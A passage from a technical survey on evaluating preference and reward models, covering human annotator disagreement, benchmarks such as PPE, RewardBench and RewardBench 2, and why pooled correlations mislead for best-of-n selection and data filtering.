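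*Judge's Verdict* gives two possible explanations for why some models agree with people unusually often. The models may filter out human mistakes, or they may follow the majority view and miss the reasons a careful minority disagrees. Both kinds of model would have high agreement rates, so those rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Mistakes and differences in taste

The ceiling applies to a model whose only inputs are the prompt and the responses. If judges disagree because they are careless, only better labels could raise the ceiling. If they disagree because their tastes differ, a model that is also given the judge's identity could exceed it.

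Some disagreement is due to error. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked false statements. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, agreement among researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. When Zheng and colleagues showed annotators GPT-4 judgments that differed from their own, the annotators were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Both results probably overstate how much disagreement is error, since people also defer to colleagues and to confident explanations.

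Asking the same person twice avoids that problem. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called it much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If the agreement formula also holds for one person's two sessions, a model that perfectly predicted each person's settled preference would match a single session's choices about 80% of the time. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change, but if people disagree with themselves this often, differences in taste cannot explain all disagreement between people.

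Unpaid voters are harder to recheck. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes pairing a strong model with a weaker one and tracking each user's votes over time. Attentive users should favour the strong model, while careless ones should split their votes about evenly. But a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would also look careless.

Vague instructions also cause judges to disagree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three doctoral students, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models classify texts from 14 political science studies. Models disagreed most on the texts that divided the students, and a clearer rulebook raised agreement among people and between people and models. Their classification task had written rules, whereas a labeler who has to choose the "better" answer often has to decide what "better" means.

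In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguished how judges assess a response's attributes from how much they value those attributes. They had 21 judge models pick the better response in 50,013 pairs and compare the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness. When two models picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, although all 19 rated the same plan as more specific. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 23 hand-picked cases, with 62.1% agreement on the winner and 92.3% on attributes.

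The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates agreement. It excludes two models with severe position bias and counts only comparisons in which both models gave a clear verdict that stayed the same when the responses were swapped. It also averages over attributes that differ greatly in importance. Models that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, so some disagreements that look like differences in taste are about facts.

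Cao and colleagues then kept each model's attribute judgments fixed and learned new weights for them from reference labels. Depending on the dataset, these labels came from people, other models or benchmark answers. The new weights alone raised average accuracy on held-out pairs from 66.48% to 71.97%, which removed about a sixth of the models' disagreement with the labels. Every model improved. One dataset with unusually obvious style differences contributed a lot to the gain, but the other 16 still improved by an average of 4 points.

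### New annotators and stated preferences

If tastes differ, a preference model trained on one group may serve another badly. Ouyang and colleagues' model scored 69.6% on labelers left out of its training. Those labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the model came close to their agreement rate, though the formula allows a ceiling of up to 84%. This was a mild form of the problem because everyone was hired through the same screening test.

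*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested a more varied group. Its preference model, trained on some participants and tested on others, reached 72.8% accuracy, compared with an average of 58.8% for existing value-head models and 59.6% for a judge model. Different people evidently share some views about when personal details improve an answer, and the existing models had not learned them. The test included only the 291 pairs where participants found one response much better, so accuracy on everyday choices would probably be lower.

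Users can also state their preferences in the prompt, and *RMGAP* tests whether preference models follow them. For each of 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models also wrote four versions of each prompt, each suited to one response. For example, a terse, formal answer should rank highest when the prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and a chatty one when it asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

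The best of 24 models reached 69.97% pairwise accuracy, and the best score for picking the right response out of four was 49.27%. Disagreement over taste cannot explain these low scores, since the prompt specifies the taste. However, models produced the reference labels and other models filtered them, while people inspected only a random 20% of the tasks. The benchmark gives no human score for comparison, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

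### Is one ranking the right target?

Most developers train toward a single ranking that pools everyone's choices. The practical argument is that an assistant has to give some answer to a user it knows nothing about. Pooled preferences can also be very stable even when individuals disagree. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its human labels into random halves, estimated preferences from each, and found a split-half reliability of about 0.97.

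There is also a statistical argument for giving each response a single score. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a model that does this with one that estimates every pair separately. The first can learn about a response from all of its comparisons. With *K* responses, the upper bound on its error is smaller by a factor of about √*K*, or 4 for 16 responses. But this example assumes that single scores can represent the true preferences, which critics dispute.

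Critics mainly object that pooling decides whose preferences count. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that several answers can be equally valid, and that training on pooled judgments determines which of them a model keeps offering. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, adds that developers can raise agreement scores without improving the data by removing annotators who dissent. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites earlier work showing that tests against pooled labels overstate performance on subjective tasks. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) asks developers to publish each annotator's choices, because a model trained on pooled labels earns the same reward for a decisive choice whether or not people agreed.

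An experiment in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) gives some support to critics of using a single ranking. Training on every individual rating cut a toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on majority votes and 0.039 for training only on unanimous items. But averaging the ratings, which also leaves one number per item, did almost as well, at 0.229. The result is therefore a good argument against discarding the size of a disagreement, but weaker evidence against a single ranking.

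A Bradley–Terry model can keep that information if it learns from individual votes. A 60–40 split corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 and a 95–5 split to a gap of 2.9, but majority labels treat the two splits the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses vote shares from four public datasets to train models that predict a spread as well as an average score.

Agreement rates don't show whether the same people are always in the minority. Suppose people split 60–40 on every prompt. A model that always predicts the majority's choice will match 60% of individual choices, whoever is in the minority. If the minority varies randomly from prompt to prompt, each person gets the answer they prefer about 60% of the time. But if the same 40% of people always want longer answers, a single ranking favors the answer they don't want on every prompt. The case against using a single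 ranking is much stronger when this happens, and developers can recognize it only if they collect several choices from each person and record who made them.

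## Accuracy on held-out human choices

Most published accuracy figures for preference models come from fixed public test sets. To build one, researchers collect prompts, get two or more responses to each, and decide which response counts as better. Some test sets use people's votes to decide this, and others use checks of whether a response is correct.

### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Frick and colleagues built a test set of each kind and called the pair Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). For the human part, they chose 20 strong, popular language models and drew 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena so that each model appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then sampled 16,038 of the remaining votes. These came from 6,120 people, and 55% of the prompts are in English.

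The accuracy figures leave out ties. In 2024 the best result was 68.6%, from combining several judge models. The best specially trained model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6%. A rule that always picks the longer response reached 59.8%, and five of the trained models did worse. For comparison, experts in the *Chatbot Arena* study agreed with public voters on 73 to 83% of pairs.

The other part of PPE takes its labels from automatic checks. It has 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following, with 32 responses to each. To measure accuracy, Frick and colleagues sampled pairs with one correct and one incorrect response to the same prompt.

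| | All votes | Votes for the shorter response | Correct against incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge model | 67.3% | 52.3% | 68% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% | 69% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 45.8% | 60% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 62.7% | 61% |
| Always pick the longer response | 59.8% | 6.1% | 46% |

Length helps to predict votes but not to find correct answers. Nemotron ranked near the bottom across all votes, but it did better than any other model when people had preferred the shorter response. Part of a model's high score on votes can therefore come from favoring long answers, as voters do. This is a problem if the aim is to find the better answer.

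Scores on the votes have risen since 2024. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported 77.3% for a value-head model with 8 billion parameters, trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million pairs. Human annotators, language models and earlier preference models helped select the pairs. A second version, trained on extra pairs with reversed labels, reached 79.8%. Training a different base model of similar size, Qwen3-8B, on the same 26 million pairs gave only 70.6%. That 70.6% is the top score among the 21 models compared in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026), which leaves out the two higher-scoring models.

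A 7-point jump from changing the base model is surprisingly large, and 79.8% is close to the rate at which experts matched voters. It would be good to check the result on fresh votes. Frick and colleagues note that anyone running the Arena can collect these at any time. The closest check so far is the comparison by Kargi and Salinas, in which the best judge model matched 77.5% of Arena votes, but that figure excludes ties declared by either the judge model or the voters.

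### RewardBench and its saturation

Lambert and colleagues wanted the pairs in RewardBench (2024) to have clear right answers that don't depend on taste. People verified all 2,985 pairs, so a good model should in principle get every one right. Some of the chat pairs compare a response from GPT-4 Turbo with one from a far weaker model, or a response rated 10 with one rated 1. The hard chat pairs include rejected responses that read well but answer a slightly different question. Most of the safety pairs test whether a model prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous, and 250 test whether it prefers a helpful answer when a harmless request merely contains alarming words. The reasoning pairs compare working code with buggy code, and reference solutions to mathematics problems with wrong answers from a language model.

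By mid-2024 the leading model, ArmoRM, scored 96.9% on chat and 97.3% on reasoning. Only the hard chat pairs, at 76.8%, left much room for improvement. On four older test sets of human choices, including the summary comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues, it averaged 74.3%. The gap was wider for the implicit preference model in Tulu 2 DPO 70B, which scored 97.5% on chat and 52.8% on the older sets, barely better than guessing. Evidently, a model can be good at telling a good reply from a terrible one and much worse at predicting which of two reasonable replies people will choose.

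By July 2025 the best score on RewardBench was 97.8%, or about one error in 45 pairs. Such a high score leaves little room to tell good models apart. Liu and colleagues also found that, among 31 models, going from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not consistently bring gains on seven newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) adds that the benchmark favours models trained on preferences generated by GPT-4. In the mathematics pairs, a model might also pick out the reference solution by its style without checking the reasoning.

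### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* replaces the recycled prompts with new ones. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from unreleased conversations that chatbot users agreed to share. In five of the six domains, the preference model must score one good response above three bad ones. The source of the labels varies by domain. The last two columns give the scores of a value-head model and a judge model.

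| Domain | Prompts | What decides the right answer | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o and Claude agree | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks the constraint | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Several models vote, then a person checks | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies written rules, then a person checks | 96.7 | 88.1 |
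| Focus | 495 | The bad responses answer an altered prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | The team lists right and wrong answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

An instruction-following prompt might end with "Answer without the letter u". The team took all four responses to each of these prompts from the same language model, so that they would be similar in quality apart from whether they met the constraint. In one focus example, a user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The good response gives those reasons, while the bad ones discuss the bomb's environmental effects, its influence on international relations and changes in public opinion.

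The ties domain covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a model's scores for the seven colors range from 4 to 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 3.5. The order is correct, but the gap of 0.5 is smaller than the spread of 1, so the model fails the second part. In reinforcement learning, such a preference model would push a language model toward the highest-scoring color more strongly than away from a wrong answer.

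The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one prompt in the ties domain counts nearly five times as much as one in the focus domain. Scores on the small domains are also imprecise. With 160 prompts, a score of 66% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

Preference models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the first version. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), judge and critique-based models with 4 and 8 billion parameters lost between 20 and 27 points. The four-way format could account for much of this, since a model that picks the better response in 90% of two-way comparisons would rank it above all three bad responses only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. But a model's errors tend to fall on the same prompts, which makes the format's effect smaller, so the new prompts are probably harder as well.

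Liu and colleagues reported the highest published score, 86.5, in July 2025 for the version of their model with the extra reversed pairs. LMUnit, a model that checks responses against specific written criteria, scored 82.1, and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5 as a judge model. The highest score in the September 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues was 78.2. The judge models in these comparisons are from 2024 and 2025, and the best general models of late 2026 are far stronger, so the judge models' scores are probably out of date.

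### How well the benchmarks agree

*RewardBench 2* also tested 17 of its own preference models on other benchmarks and computed the Pearson correlation between their scores on each one and their scores on *RewardBench 2*. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other. The correlation was 0.89 for PPE's human votes, 0.95 for PPE's correctness pairs, 0.97 for the first RewardBench, and 0.96 for RM-Bench, which varies the style of responses.

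These numbers make the benchmarks look more interchangeable than they are, because three of the 17 models were deliberately bad ones, trained on data with flipped preferences. The worst scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2 and 36.2% on the votes, and points that far from the rest pull a correlation toward 1. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of 0.81 with the correctness pairs and only 0.46 with the votes. One of the three scored just 41.4 on RewardBench 2 but 62.2% on the votes, which was as good as many models that scored above 60 on RewardBench 2.

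The link is weaker still among models from different developers. The scores Liu and colleagues list for 24 older open value-head models give a correlation of 0.04 between RewardBench 2 and PPE's votes. Leaving out one outlier, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, raises it to 0.31. That model scored 76.7 on RewardBench 2 but 52.3% on the votes, while Starling-RM-34B scored 45.5 on RewardBench 2 and 62.8% on the votes. Starling's lead on the votes is partly due to response length, since Frick and colleagues found it right on only 39% of the pairs in which people chose the shorter response.

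The two groups give such different results because their models have different origins. The 17 models have closely related base models and training data, so they differ mostly in overall quality. The 24 come from many developers, some of whom had probably tuned their models to the first RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* also reports a hint of this, as scores on the two versions of the benchmark matched less closely for outside models than for the team's own. The lower correlations are more relevant to someone choosing among public models.

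A high average also does not guarantee good results in a narrower field. *PRMB* (2026) tests preference models on long counselling dialogues. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 and got 73.1% of the *PRMB* pairs right. A model from the same series with less than a tenth as many parameters scored only 61.3 on RewardBench 2 but got 76.0% of the pairs right. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) cites earlier doubts about whether accuracy on fixed, narrow test sets carries over to other uses.

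### What the labels stand for

A score on PPE's votes estimates how often a model would predict the choice of an Arena visitor. Visitors overlook errors and like long answers, and a model can score higher by doing the same. Labels from automatic checks avoid this, but Frick and colleagues acknowledge that using them assumes expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That assumption is reasonable for a mathematics problem but doesn't help with a request for a poem, and the labels don't distinguish a well-explained correct answer from a poorly explained one.

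The factuality labels in RewardBench 2 need more caution because language models assigned them. GPT-4o sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate, Claude then picked the most accurate of each set of four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of prompts where the two models disagreed. People only spot-checked the rest. Requiring the two models to agree removes many careless labels but not the errors that both make, and discarding disputed prompts probably removes some of the hardest ones.

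GPT-4o's role in setting the test labels could also favour particular training data. The team trained preference models on one dataset with GPT-4o's preferences and on another, Skywork, that combines existing preference collections. For each of the five base models it tried with both datasets, the GPT-4o data gave a factuality score 8 to 13 points higher. The models may have learned more about facts from that data, but some of the gain may come from learning GPT-4o's judgments.

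In the focus domain, the team checked its method for producing bad responses rather than every example. No person individually checked the labels for the focus and factuality prompts, which together make up over half of RewardBench 2. Researchers still treat the benchmark's labels as ground truth. For example, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) does so when combining the outputs of 174 preference models.

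None of this makes verified labels worse than votes. RewardBench 2 is more useful to a developer who wants fewer false statements in a language model's answers, while PPE's votes are more useful to one who wants to please Arena visitors. There is also evidence linking RewardBench 2 scores to results in best-of-n selection, and PPE scores to human ratings of newly trained models.

### Contamination and the choice of responses

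A test measures little if its pairs, or close copies of them, were in the training data. This is hard to rule out because public preference collections contain a lot of data taken from one another. Liu and colleagues gathered pairs from over 40 public sources and removed any that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark's opening prompt. That filter misses prompts shorter than 13 words, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", so they also ran a stricter check for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in both the prompts and the responses, though this can still miss paraphrases.

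New prompts prevent leakage only for a while. The prompts in RewardBench 2 were new when it came out in 2025, but anyone can now train on them, deliberately or by accident. Frick and colleagues call leakage "a very real possibility" for PPE too. Votes have an advantage here because the Arena produces new ones all the time.

The choice of responses matters as much as the choice of prompts. Frick and colleagues favoured language models already trained on preferences, expecting their responses to be harder to tell apart. The *RewardBench 2* team found that errors language models made naturally were harder to detect than errors they were instructed to make. A little over half of the benchmark's factuality prompts still use instructed errors, because natural errors alone would have given too few examples.

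A preference model also tends to favour responses from the language model it was built on. *RewardBench 2* used its preference models to rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Those built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu each ranked responses from their own family higher than the other preference models did. If most of the good responses in a test set came from Llama, preference models built on Llama would have an unfair advantage, so *RewardBench 2* uses responses from 20 language models.

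The responses in a test set also go out of date. All 20 language models in PPE's vote set date from 2024 or earlier, so accuracy on their answers may be a poor predictor of accuracy on answers from late-2026 models, whose mistakes are fewer and harder to spot.

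## Ranking several responses to one prompt

Pairwise benchmarks such as PPE compare only responses to the same prompt. But when a judge model scores each response separately, researchers often pool all the responses in the dataset and compute one correlation between the scores and the reference labels. That correlation can be high even if the model ranks the responses to each prompt badly. Some prompts get better responses than others, and a model that gives higher scores to responses to those prompts will agree with the labels overall.

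### Prompt means and remainders

Suppose people rate three responses to an easy prompt and three to a hard one, and a model scores the same six.

| Response | Human rating | Model score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, A | 9 | 7 |
| Easy prompt, B | 8 | 8 |
| Easy prompt, C | 7 | 9 |
| Hard prompt, D | 3 | 1 |
| Hard prompt, E | 2 | 2 |
| Hard prompt, F | 1 | 3 |

The model reverses the human order on both prompts, but the correlation over all six responses is 0.86.

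To see why, split each score into the average for its prompt and a remainder. For response *i* to prompt *x*, let the model's score be $S_{x,i} = \bar{S}_x + s_{x,i}$ and the human rating be $H_{x,i} = \bar{H}_x + h_{x,i}$. The remainders for each prompt add up to zero, so the covariance has only two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(S, H) = \underbrace{\text{Cov}(\bar{S}, \bar{H})}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\text{Cov}(s, h)}_{\text{within prompts}}$$

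In the example, the human and model scores both average 8 for the easy prompt and 2 for the hard one. These averages are 3 above and 3 below the overall average of 5, so the between-prompt part of the covariance is 9. Subtracting each prompt's average leaves remainders of 1, 0 and −1 for people and −1, 0 and 1 for the model, so the within-prompt part is −0.67. The total covariance is 9 − 0.67 = 8.33. Each variance is 9 + 0.67 = 9.67, so the correlation is 8.33/9.67 = 0.86. The within-prompt correlation, which uses only the remainders, is −1.

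The pooled correlation is therefore a weighted sum:

$$r = r_{\text{between}} \sqrt{B_S B_H} + r_{\text{within}} \sqrt{W_S W_H}$$

*B* is the share of each variance that lies between prompts, and *W* is the share within them. Best-of-n selection depends only on how far each response's score is from the prompt average, because all candidates share that average.

### A correlation of 0.47 and a fifth of the possible gain

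*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the problem on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, none of them deliberately bad. The study compared a judge model's scores from 0 to 100 with stored reference scores. It then calculated what share of the possible improvement over random selection would come from choosing the response the judge scored highest. This share is a version of the best-of-5 score for four responses, computed from averages over all prompts.

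| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all responses | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Pairs to which the judge gave equal scores | 67% |
| Correct order on untied pairs | 67.6% |
| Best response picked (guessing: 25%) | 31.6% |
| Captured gain | 21.0% |

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By the formula above, within-prompt agreement contributed only 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.06, to the pooled correlation of 0.47. The remaining 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had better responses.

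A within-prompt correlation of *r* = 0.27 would limit the gain even without ties. Suppose quality and scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread. If both are measured from their prompt averages, a response with score *s* has an average quality of *r* × *s*. The highest of four scores is on average as far above the mean as the highest of four qualities, so picking the highest-scoring response achieves a share *r* of the possible gain. That would be 27% here, so ties and other departures from these assumptions reduce the share by only about 6 percentage points.

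The judge's scores tied more often than its use of only about 20 distinct scores would explain. If it had used all 20 equally often, two unrelated scores would match only 5% of the time. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) examined 480 responses in a public sample from the same project and found that 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Breaking the ties improved accuracy only a little. When Landesberg averaged five scores per response on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, and accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%.

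The choice of candidates affected the results much more. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the pooled correlation rose to 0.82 and the captured gain to 67.2%, even though the judge ordered the original four no better than before. A developer choosing among similar drafts would learn little from these higher figures, as with the easy chat pairs in RewardBench.

### Where the reference scores came from

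Landesberg reused the reference scores from an earlier project unchanged. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes that project's data, which has the same number of Arena prompts and the same five sources of responses. GPT-5 produced the reference scores, and a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, produced the judge scores. Sood reports the same two models, based on the project's public repository. The main results of the 5,000-prompt study therefore measure agreement with a language model and use no human ratings.

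It is also unclear which model was the judge. The judge named in the 2026 paper is the same version of GPT-5 that produced the reference scores, which would mean that two sets of scores from GPT-5 agreed only weakly. The main analysis probably used the stored GPT-4.1-nano scores instead. In a 40-prompt pilot in the same paper, GPT-5 captured 79.8% of the possible gain. In another test, GPT-4.1-nano's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 with scores from GPT-5.2. These correlations are almost the same as those in the main results.

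The difference between pooled and within-prompt agreement does not depend on which judge it was. Landesberg tested five other judges against the stored scores on about 500 of the prompts:

| Judge model | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Captured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
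| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 may lead partly because it is similar to GPT-5. On mathematics problems from PPE, where the labels came from an automatic check, the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30. Only 30% of the variance in those labels was between prompts, so agreement about prompts could add less to the pooled correlation.

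Rescaling the scores, for example to correct a judge's habit of scoring too high, cannot fix a poor within-prompt order.

### Scoring separately or comparing directly

A judge model can score each response separately (pointwise judging) or compare two responses directly (pairwise judging). Landesberg tested both methods on the same 7,000 pairs, again using the stored scores as reference labels.

| Method | Ties | Accuracy, with half credit for ties | Captured gain, best of two |
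|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

On the 3,662 pairs where only the separate scores tied, direct comparison nearly always chose a response, and its accuracy was 78.5%. The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad response, but both methods judged them, so they cannot explain the whole difference between the two methods.

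A change of judge might explain some of the threefold improvement on pairs. If the separate scores came from GPT-4.1-nano and the comparisons from GPT-5, the test changed the model as well as the method. Landesberg also ran a stricter best-of-four test in which the same model scored the responses separately and compared all six pairs for each prompt. Direct comparison did worse. GPT-4.1-mini captured 26.2% of the gain with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons on 100 prompts, while GPT-5 captured 79.8% and 68.6% on 40 prompts. These samples are small, but they are a good reason not to assume that the improvement will carry over to larger sets of responses.

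Sood's general argument for comparisons is similar to the one for human labelers. A 65% win rate keeps its meaning even if a judge's scale drifts, but it does not distinguish narrow wins from large ones. Sood's evidence comes from differences between separate scores, not from direct comparisons. On 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt, with GPT-5's scores as reference labels, the judge scored 47% as ties and got 22 of the other 26 right. But 18 of those 26 included a deliberately unhelpful response, and the judge got four of the remaining eight right, the same as guessing.

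Direct comparison also becomes expensive as the number of responses grows, because eight responses need eight separate scores but 28 pairwise comparisons. In Landesberg's best-of-four test, comparing all pairs used more than twice as many tokens (the word fragments that determine what a model costs to run) as scoring each response separately.

### Preference graphs built from human judgments

Landesberg's main test used model-made labels. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests ranking with labels that came mostly from people. It covers 842 instructions, each with several constraints, such as a word limit or a required tone. For each instruction, a single language model wrote all eight responses so that they would differ less in style.

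College students judged whether each response met each constraint, except where an existing program could check it. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. Suppose a prompt asks for a short response, no headings, and a particular tone. Response A meets the first two constraints, B meets only the first, and C meets only the third. A beats B, but C has no fixed order relative to either, even though A meets more constraints than C. This rule avoids deciding how much tone matters compared with length.

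The better-than relations form a preference graph, in which each point is a response and each arrow leads from a worse response to a better one. Two annotators checked every arrow, and the team kept the 71.2% that both accepted. The average graph has about seven responses and 11 arrows, so roughly half of the possible pairs have a definite order.

The team scored each judge's ranking with tau-b, the version of Kendall's tau for data with ties. People never tie on the pairs that arrows connect, so on those pairs the formula becomes

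$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D)(C + D + T_m)}}$$

With six pairs correct (*C*), two wrong (*D*) and two tied by the judge (*Tₘ*), tau-b is 4/√(8 × 10), or 0.45.

The benchmark covers 14 general language models and eight specially trained preference models. The general models did up to two tasks. In one, they checked a response against a list of the constraints, and the response's score was the share of constraints it met. In the other, they compared every pair of responses without the list, and the team turned their choices into Elo scores. The specially trained models also judged responses without the list.

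| Judge | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| People not involved in the labelling | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (value-head) | not tested | 0.133 |
| RRM-32B (critique-based) | not tested | 0.072 |

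All eight specially trained models scored below 0.14 without the list. For a model that never ties, a tau-b of 0.133 means ordering about 57% of pairs correctly. The same Skywork model did well on RewardBench 2, so it is evidently much better at rejecting clearly flawed responses than at ordering several attempts by one language model. It did worst, with a tau-b of −0.49, on instructions whose system prompt (the developer's standing orders to the chatbot) often conflicted with the user's request, because it tended to favour responses that obeyed the user and broke the developer's rules. The strongest general model tested dates from late 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap with people.

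Ranking responses more accurately did not always help a judge pick a better one. The team collected eight responses to each of 300 new prompts and had people check the response each judge picked. All 12 general models that did both tasks had a higher tau-b with the list, but eight of them picked better responses without it. One possible reason is that a list of about five constraints often leaves several responses tied for first place. The differences were small, as the picked responses met 80% to 86% of the constraints on average.

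### Selecting across prompts

The best-of-n test ignores each prompt's average score, but developers who filter training data need it. They may score thousands of responses to many prompts and keep the top 30%, which means comparing responses to different prompts.

Adding the same constant to all scores for one prompt preserves the gaps between them, and so their order, but it can change which responses a filter keeps. In the example with six responses, a developer who keeps the three with the highest scores gets A, B and C, which have an average human rating of 8. If the model added 10 to every score for the hard prompt, the developer would keep D, E and F, which have an average of 2. The developer gets the best possible set with the original scores, even though the model orders every pair within a prompt wrongly in both cases.

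Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, test this kind of selection by measuring the average rating of the responses that a model keeps. Their main data come from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which one person rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They trained value-head models to predict these ratings. If *e* is a response's score minus its rating, and *ē* is the average of *e* over the responses to one prompt, the average squared error splits the same way as the covariance:

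$$\text{average of } e^2 = \text{average of } (e - \bar{e})^2 + \bar{e}^2$$

The first term penalizes errors in the differences between responses, and the second penalizes an error in the prompt's average score. One version of the model trained on both terms, another on only the first, and a third on both but with the average ratings shuffled among prompts.

On 1,123 held-out prompts, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without the second term had the highest within-prompt accuracy, at 0.761, compared with 0.753 for the model trained on both terms. But when each model chose 30% of the responses to keep, those chosen by the model without the second term had an average rating 0.118 points lower. The version trained with averages shuffled among prompts did about as badly, so the second term's benefit came from matching averages to the right prompts. The result held in all five training runs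 and for a smaller model.

Another test subtracted each prompt's average score on 12 separately generated responses from the scores of existing preference models. This leaves every within-prompt ranking unchanged. Responses selected using the unadjusted scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Subtracting the averages lowered those ratings by 0.15 to 0.33 points for three models trained on pairs and by 0.07 to 0.15 points for three trained on ratings. The Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain prompt averages, but the models trained on pairs had evidently learned something useful about them, perhaps because the features of a good response are similar across prompts.

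Even so, most of the remaining improvement would have come from better choices about how many responses to keep from each prompt. Perfect choices would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points, with the models' own ranking within each prompt left unchanged. Correcting that ranking as well would have added only about 0.05 points.

A higher average rating is not always the right goal, because selecting by unadjusted scores favours prompts that already have good responses, and a developer may lose examples of difficult tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on data filtered with and without the adjustment and found no difference in how often judge models preferred the trained models' answers.

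### Matching the measure to the decision

| Decision | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Keep the best of *n* responses to each prompt | Top-1 accuracy and captured gain, with the same *n* and equally similar responses |
| Reward each response relative to others for the same prompt | Tau-b within each prompt |
| Keep a fixed share of responses to many prompts | Average human rating of the kept responses |
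| Keep every response above a fixed score | Number kept and their average rating, on new data |

The last decision depends most on the scale of the scores. *Poolwise* reports that thresholds chosen to keep 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer test data kept 26% to 35% of the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 46% to 60% of responses for five of the six models.

A pooled correlation fits none of these decisions well because it mixes agreement about prompts with agreement about responses, in proportions that depend on the dataset. If developers pick the best response to each prompt and then keep only the most promising prompts, they need to measure the two kinds of agreement separately, because a model can be good at one step and poor at the other.

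## Consistency under reordered, repeated and restyled inputs

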